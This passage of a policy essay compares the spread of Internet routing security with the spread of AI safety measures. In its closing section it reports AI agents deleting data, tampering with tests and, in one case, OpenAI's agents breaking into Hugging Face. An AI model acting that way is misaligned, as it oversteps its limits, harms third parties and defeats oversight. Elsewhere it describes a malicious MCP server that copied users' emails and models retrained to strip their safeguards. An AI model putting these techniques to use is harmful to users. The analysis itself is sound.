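The best evidence against the prediction is that nearly all developers train their models to refuse openly malicious requests. Z.ai has no frontier safety policy, but its GLM-5.2 refused most such requests in the US government's tests. Refusing these requests has spread further than publishing a safety framework. Similarly, networks have long rejected prefixes more specific than a /24, a crude check that places almost no burden on them. The prediction should therefore be limited to checks that burden the checker or that an outsider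 has verified. It will have failed if, when California's registry opens, as many frontier developers have passed an independent audit of their safeguards as have published a framework.

### Prediction 2: enforcement concentrates in a few large firms, whose customers inherit it

In the false-record experiment, 62% of the networks that filtering protected relied entirely on filters that others ran. Similarly, AI companies that build on a hosted model inherit its developer's safeguards.

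Nobody has counted how many deployers rely on this protection, but two kinds of evidence suggest that deployers inherit less of it than a small network does. The first is that many image apps lacked the watermarks that their model's developer uses. The second is from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024. It has become the most common way to connect AI agents to outside tools. The protocol's specification leaves it to users to understand and approve what their agents do, and its official registry has postponed checking tools for malicious code, as Bucknall and colleagues report.

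Customers can also inherit a weakness. In April 2026 the company OX Security disclosed that MCP's official development kits pass certain commands to the operating system without checking them. Every server built with those kits had the same problem. Anthropic replied that the protocol assumes a trustworthy configuration, so application developers are responsible for adding safeguards. A large carrier that took this view of route filtering would leave its customers to filter routes themselves.

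The prediction is therefore plausible for hosted models and doubtful for the tools around them. A survey of deployers could settle it. The prediction would be wrong if most deployers ran their own classifiers, or if most AI use moved to open-weight models that companies run themselves.

### Prediction 3: measures that need every party in a chain stall

BGPsec became a standard in 2017, but hardly any networks use it. Other Internet standards have also spread slowly. APNIC's *Why is securing BGP just so damn hard?* (2019) attributes the slow move to IPv6, the newer system of Internet addresses, to the lack of a clear advantage for early adopters. Established providers had enough old addresses, and switching neither raised their revenue nor cut their costs. IPv6 has been a standard since 1998 and reaches about half of Internet users, according to Bucknall and colleagues. DNSSEC, which adds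 signatures to the directory of domain names, dates from 2005, and its adoption is still below 10 percent.

Content Credentials, the signed history of a picture or video, fit the pattern. In The Washington Post's test, all eight platforms stripped them from an uploaded video. Viewers see credentials only if every step works, so the success rates multiply. If 40% of AI-made pictures start with credentials, 80% of those survive editing, and platforms preserve and show half of what reaches them, viewers see credentials on 16% of AI-made pictures. A platform that raises its share from 50% to 60% lifts the total only to about 19%.

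MCP is the main counterexample. It is useless unless both the agent and the tool support it, yet by February 2026, about 15 months after its release, it had some 70,000 servers. The difference is that a company offering its tool through MCP could reach new customers straight away. A chain stalls when early adopters have to wait for the benefit, as they do with BGPsec and with credentials that platforms delete.

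Engineers can also choose measures that require fewer parties to cooperate. *Rethinking Security For Internet Routing* recommends that most routers combine simple filters with weaker cryptographic protocols instead of waiting for a complete solution. An invisible watermark is a similar compromise for pictures. It records much less than a complete, signed edit history, but only the generator and the final reader have to cooperate, so watermarks should spread faster.

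A joint pause in AI development also requires everyone to take part, at least on the terms the leading companies have set. The routing record gives little reason to expect one to happen voluntarily.

This prediction will be wrong if, by the end of 2028, most large platforms preserve and display Content Credentials even in countries where no law requires it. If they do so only in California, it will be because of the law there.

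### Prediction 4: jumps follow defaults, chokepoints and mandates more than persuasion

The routing record is good evidence for defaults, because signing jumped in China and Indonesia after registries did most of the signing work for address holders. The evidence for chokepoints is mixed, since they stopped bad routes but did little to make holders sign. The record doesn't show whether the American mandate would have worked, because it never took effect.

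HTTPS provides some of the missing evidence. It became a standard in 2000, but in 2017 half of the most popular websites still didn't use it by default. According to Bucknall and colleagues, HTTPS became widespread only after the Let's Encrypt service made certificates free and easy to get, browsers began warning users about insecure sites, and the US government required it on federal websites. *Building Trust* (2024) also credits simple tools for the rapid spread of software signing after the SolarWinds attack of 2020, and expresses hope that AI safety tools will spread in the same way. But it warns that making a model safer may mean limiting its abilities, a tradeoff that website owners did not face with encryption.

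Persuasion may matter more than the prediction implies. Schulmann and colleagues date the registries' promotion of RPKI to 2018 and the push for filtering through MANRS, the voluntary routing code, to 2020. Adoption grew considerably in the following years. Indonesia's registry made signing easy and also approached members directly thousands of times, so nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the default from that of persuasion.

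Persuasion has led AI companies to adopt safety policies. Anthropic says that its first policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within a few months. The timing supports this, although all three companies were under the same public pressure. Most of the other policies came after a summit pledge. But nearly all of these successes consist of publishing documents, which requires little of a company.

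Mandates may achieve only what they explicitly require. California requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu found that accounts of the revisions failed to identify 60% of changes in the three completed before the law took effect and 67% in the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect, but they give no sign that developers became much more candid. A company can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes requiring a complete list, which a marked-up copy of the old text would provide.

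Labelling will provide the clearest test of mandates. Only 38% of the image generators in the earlier study produced machine-readable marks, which the EU now requires. If somebody repeats the study at the end of 2027 and the share is still around 40%, the case for mandates will be much weaker.

### Prediction 5: partial adoption leaves exposure that adopters don't see

In the March 2025 simulations, the victim's own routing table showed nothing wrong in about a quarter of the successful hijacks of smaller prefixes. The carrier SEACOM had filtered a false route, but its traffic was still misdirected because a network further along the path had accepted that route.

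The closest AI case involves a tool rather than a model. An unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark worked normally for 15 versions, then began secretly copying users' emails to an outside server. A company using the best-guarded model on the market could still have had its emails copied, because its agent would have behaved as intended and the model's safeguards would have had nothing to detect. Like SEACOM, the company would have protected its own part of the path but lost data further along.

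Model developers rarely learn where banned users go, so they may record less misuse on their own systems while total misuse stays the same.

The prediction would be wrong if developers pooled their records and could tell where most banned users had gone, or if companies harmed through a third-party tool usually found the warning signs in their own logs.

### No registry records what a safe answer is

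A router can check an announcement against a ROA because the ROA records a simple fact about who may announce what. No comparable list of safe models or safe outputs exists. Anthropic expected its thresholds for dangerous abilities to be clear dividing lines, but found them much more ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, but such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

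The best reply is that the comparison requires only claims that a machine can check, not a registry of safe answers. Some AI measures meet that standard, since software can verify the signature on a picture, a customer's identity documents or a marked-up change to a policy. ROAs are fallible too, since record-keeping errors explain nearly all invalid routes. This reply is good for labels and account checks, but it doesn't help with judging whether a model is safe enough to release.

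The prediction that publishing will spread faster than checking is stronger for AI, because checking is harder there. The prediction about defaults is weaker, because China's registry could sign routes for carriers using its own records of which addresses they held, but nobody else can complete a developer's risk assessment. Defaults should still work for things software can do automatically, such as attaching a watermark or warning a user about an uncertified tool server.

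### The person seeking harmful help picks the model

When an Internet provider filters out invalid routes, the networks behind it are safer, and a hijacker can't opt out of the filtering. But if one AI company refuses to help with an attack, the attacker can ask another company's model, so the intended victim gains little. A hospital, for example, can't protect itself by buying a chatbot with strong safeguards if hackers can use a different one.

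But hijackers also have some choice of provider. The one who took over addresses belonging to the Latin American registry persuaded a carrier to connect the attacker's network. Filtering is still useful, partly because many bad routes are accidents, and a network that makes a typing error hasn't sought out the least careful provider. Some harmful uses of AI are also unplanned. A person who asks for dangerous help on impulse may not look for a second model if the first refuses.

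The comparison therefore still predicts that deployers and their users will inherit protection. It doesn't predict this for third parties whom a determined attacker wants to harm, so the routing figures for protected bystanders don't apply to misuse. Hidden exposure is worse when people can freely choose a model, because those whom other systems turn away are drawn to the least guarded capable one.

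### Outsiders see little of a laboratory's internal safeguards

Researchers can send test traffic to a network to find out whether it filters invalid routes. They can't do the same for a developer's internal monitoring, its protection against theft of model parameters, or its controls on models that only its staff use.

Outsiders can test part of an AI laboratory's work. The American and British AI institutes probe a public model's refusals much as network researchers probe a filter. Routing was once hard to observe too. In 2017 researchers were still quoting operators' gossip, and the experiment that distinguishes a network's own filter from its provider's came years later. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes examining the rest of the laboratory's work by giving independent auditors secure access to non-public information, as auditors have in other industries.

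Governments already receive some of this information. California requires the largest developers to send its emergency services office a risk assessment every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must send the AI Office each update to their framework within five business days. Officials may therefore know much more than the public audits suggest.

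This difference affects how the predictions can be tested more than whether they are true. Publishing will seem to spread faster than checking partly because private checks aren't counted. Apparent jumps in adoption after a new law may also reflect better reporting of what companies were already doing. The prediction about hidden exposure is the hardest to test because it concerns what even the adopters can't see.

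### Released weights cannot be recalled

A network can withdraw a false route, and the damage to routing usually ends within minutes or hours. The YouTube hijack lasted a little over two hours. Open-weight models, by contrast, "can be spread quickly and irreversibly" (*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026). People have already adapted thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends that developers assess the harm a model could do after malicious retraining, rather than the harm it could do as released.

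The contrast is less sharp for two reasons. Hosted models can still be withdrawn, as when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. A released model may also become less dangerous over time, at least for hacking, as defenders fix the flaws it can find. This second reason applies much less to biology, because there is no equivalent of a software update to protect people from a new virus.

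Network operators could learn from mistakes under partial adoption because most routing mistakes were brief. An AI developer that releases open weights cannot recall them, so checks have to come before release. Chokepoints, such as websites that host models, are still useful, but they must act early. A site can refuse an unsafe model on the first day, but removing it a month later leaves existing copies in use. Hidden exposure also lasts longer because nobody can monitor those copies centrally.

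### A handful of developers instead of 80,000 networks

Rules for frontier AI have to apply to far fewer organisations than rules for routing. California's main duties apply only to the largest developers. Smaller companies that train equally large models have lighter duties, such as publishing transparency reports and protecting whistleblowers, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). Control of MCP is even more concentrated. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, each appoint a member of the foundation's governing board, and two lead maintainers have the final say over the protocol and could change a default for tens of thousands of servers.

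Routing and AI differ less in the number of actors that matter than it first appears. Routing has 80,000 networks, but ten of them accounted for about half of the new entries in China's signed records. AI has few frontier developers, but it has many deployers and a growing number of capable open-weight models from different countries. Each holdout also has more influence in a small group. Most people never notice if one of 80,000 networks doesn't filter, but one unguarded frontier model can be enough to serve every determined attacker.

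Mandates and changes of default are easier with few developers, so that prediction still holds for AI, perhaps more strongly than for routing. Measures that involve only developers, such as sharing information about banned accounts, have a better chance than BGPsec did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) suggests that outside bodies should decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether they have succeeded, and that countries should harmonise their rules. This is easier to imagine for ten companies than for 80,000 networks. Media labels benefit much less from the small number of developers because they also depend on countless apps and websites.

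If only a few firms build the strongest models, those firms will inevitably run most of the safeguards on them. Confirming the prediction that enforcement will be concentrated would then be weak evidence that AI resembles routing.

### Routing had fifteen years

MCP reached 70,000 servers in 15 months, while the early Internet took about two decades to connect a similar number of computers. Bucknall and colleagues think that adding security to agent protocols will be at least as hard as it was for the Internet. MCP is already accumulating old weaknesses. It introduced a way for agents to prove their authority in March 2025, and researchers later found flaws in how 96.6% of the servers they tested had implemented part of it. A revision that November moved to a different method but kept the old one as a fallback so existing software would still work.

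AI companies can also adopt safeguards faster than network operators adopted route validation. A company that hosts its own model can add a classifier for all its customers at once, without waiting for thousands of operators to replace old equipment. Slow adoption was not inevitable even in routing, since China closed most of its gap within months once its registry acted.

The order of events should therefore carry over better than the dates. Publishing may still come before checking, but the gap could open and close within a few years. Because AI changes faster, a count of adopters can also go out of date even when no one has dropped a measure, which is much less of a problem in routing. A ROA remains correct until the holder changes its network, but a developer has to test its safeguards again for every new model.

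### When the developer's own system fails

The problems of displacement, free choice of model and dependence on adoption by others all concern misuse, in which a person intends harm. Other safeguards address AI systems that act against their developer's wishes. A company that monitors its agents can stop them from deleting its data, tampering with its tests or breaking into somebody else's computers. It benefits from the first day, whether or not its rivals do the same.

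The two kinds of safeguard already differ in Anthropic's policy. For systems that might sabotage its work, the company expects to meet its own recommended industry standard on its own, though it doesn't guarantee this. It also plans to keep central records of all critical development work and have AI search them for signs of trouble. But for defending model parameters against the most capable governments, Anthropic cites a RAND report that judged the necessary level of security "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

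Self-interest doesn't ensure that a company will take enough care. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they harmed another company, and a much worse failure could harm people who have no connection with any developer. A company that counts only its own losses will spend too little on preventing such failures, especially when it is racing competitors. In routing, firms also neglect checks that would plainly help them. None of the eight providers in the survey on invalid routes automatically compared its signed records with its live announcements, although a mismatch could cut off its own customers.

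The prediction about stalled chains barely applies to these safeguards, because one company can adopt them alone. Hidden exposure remains a danger, but it comes from gaps in the company's monitoring of its own systems rather than from a rival's failure to adopt. Publishing may not come first either, because a company has good reason to monitor its agents without disclosing how. Public documents will therefore probably understate what it does.

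For AI, accidents may also matter more than defaults or laws. Eleven years after the YouTube hijack, address holders had signed fewer than a fifth of routes, partly because no single network could fix the problem. OpenAI could act without waiting for anyone else, and within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in it was rewriting its safety rules and running new monitoring.
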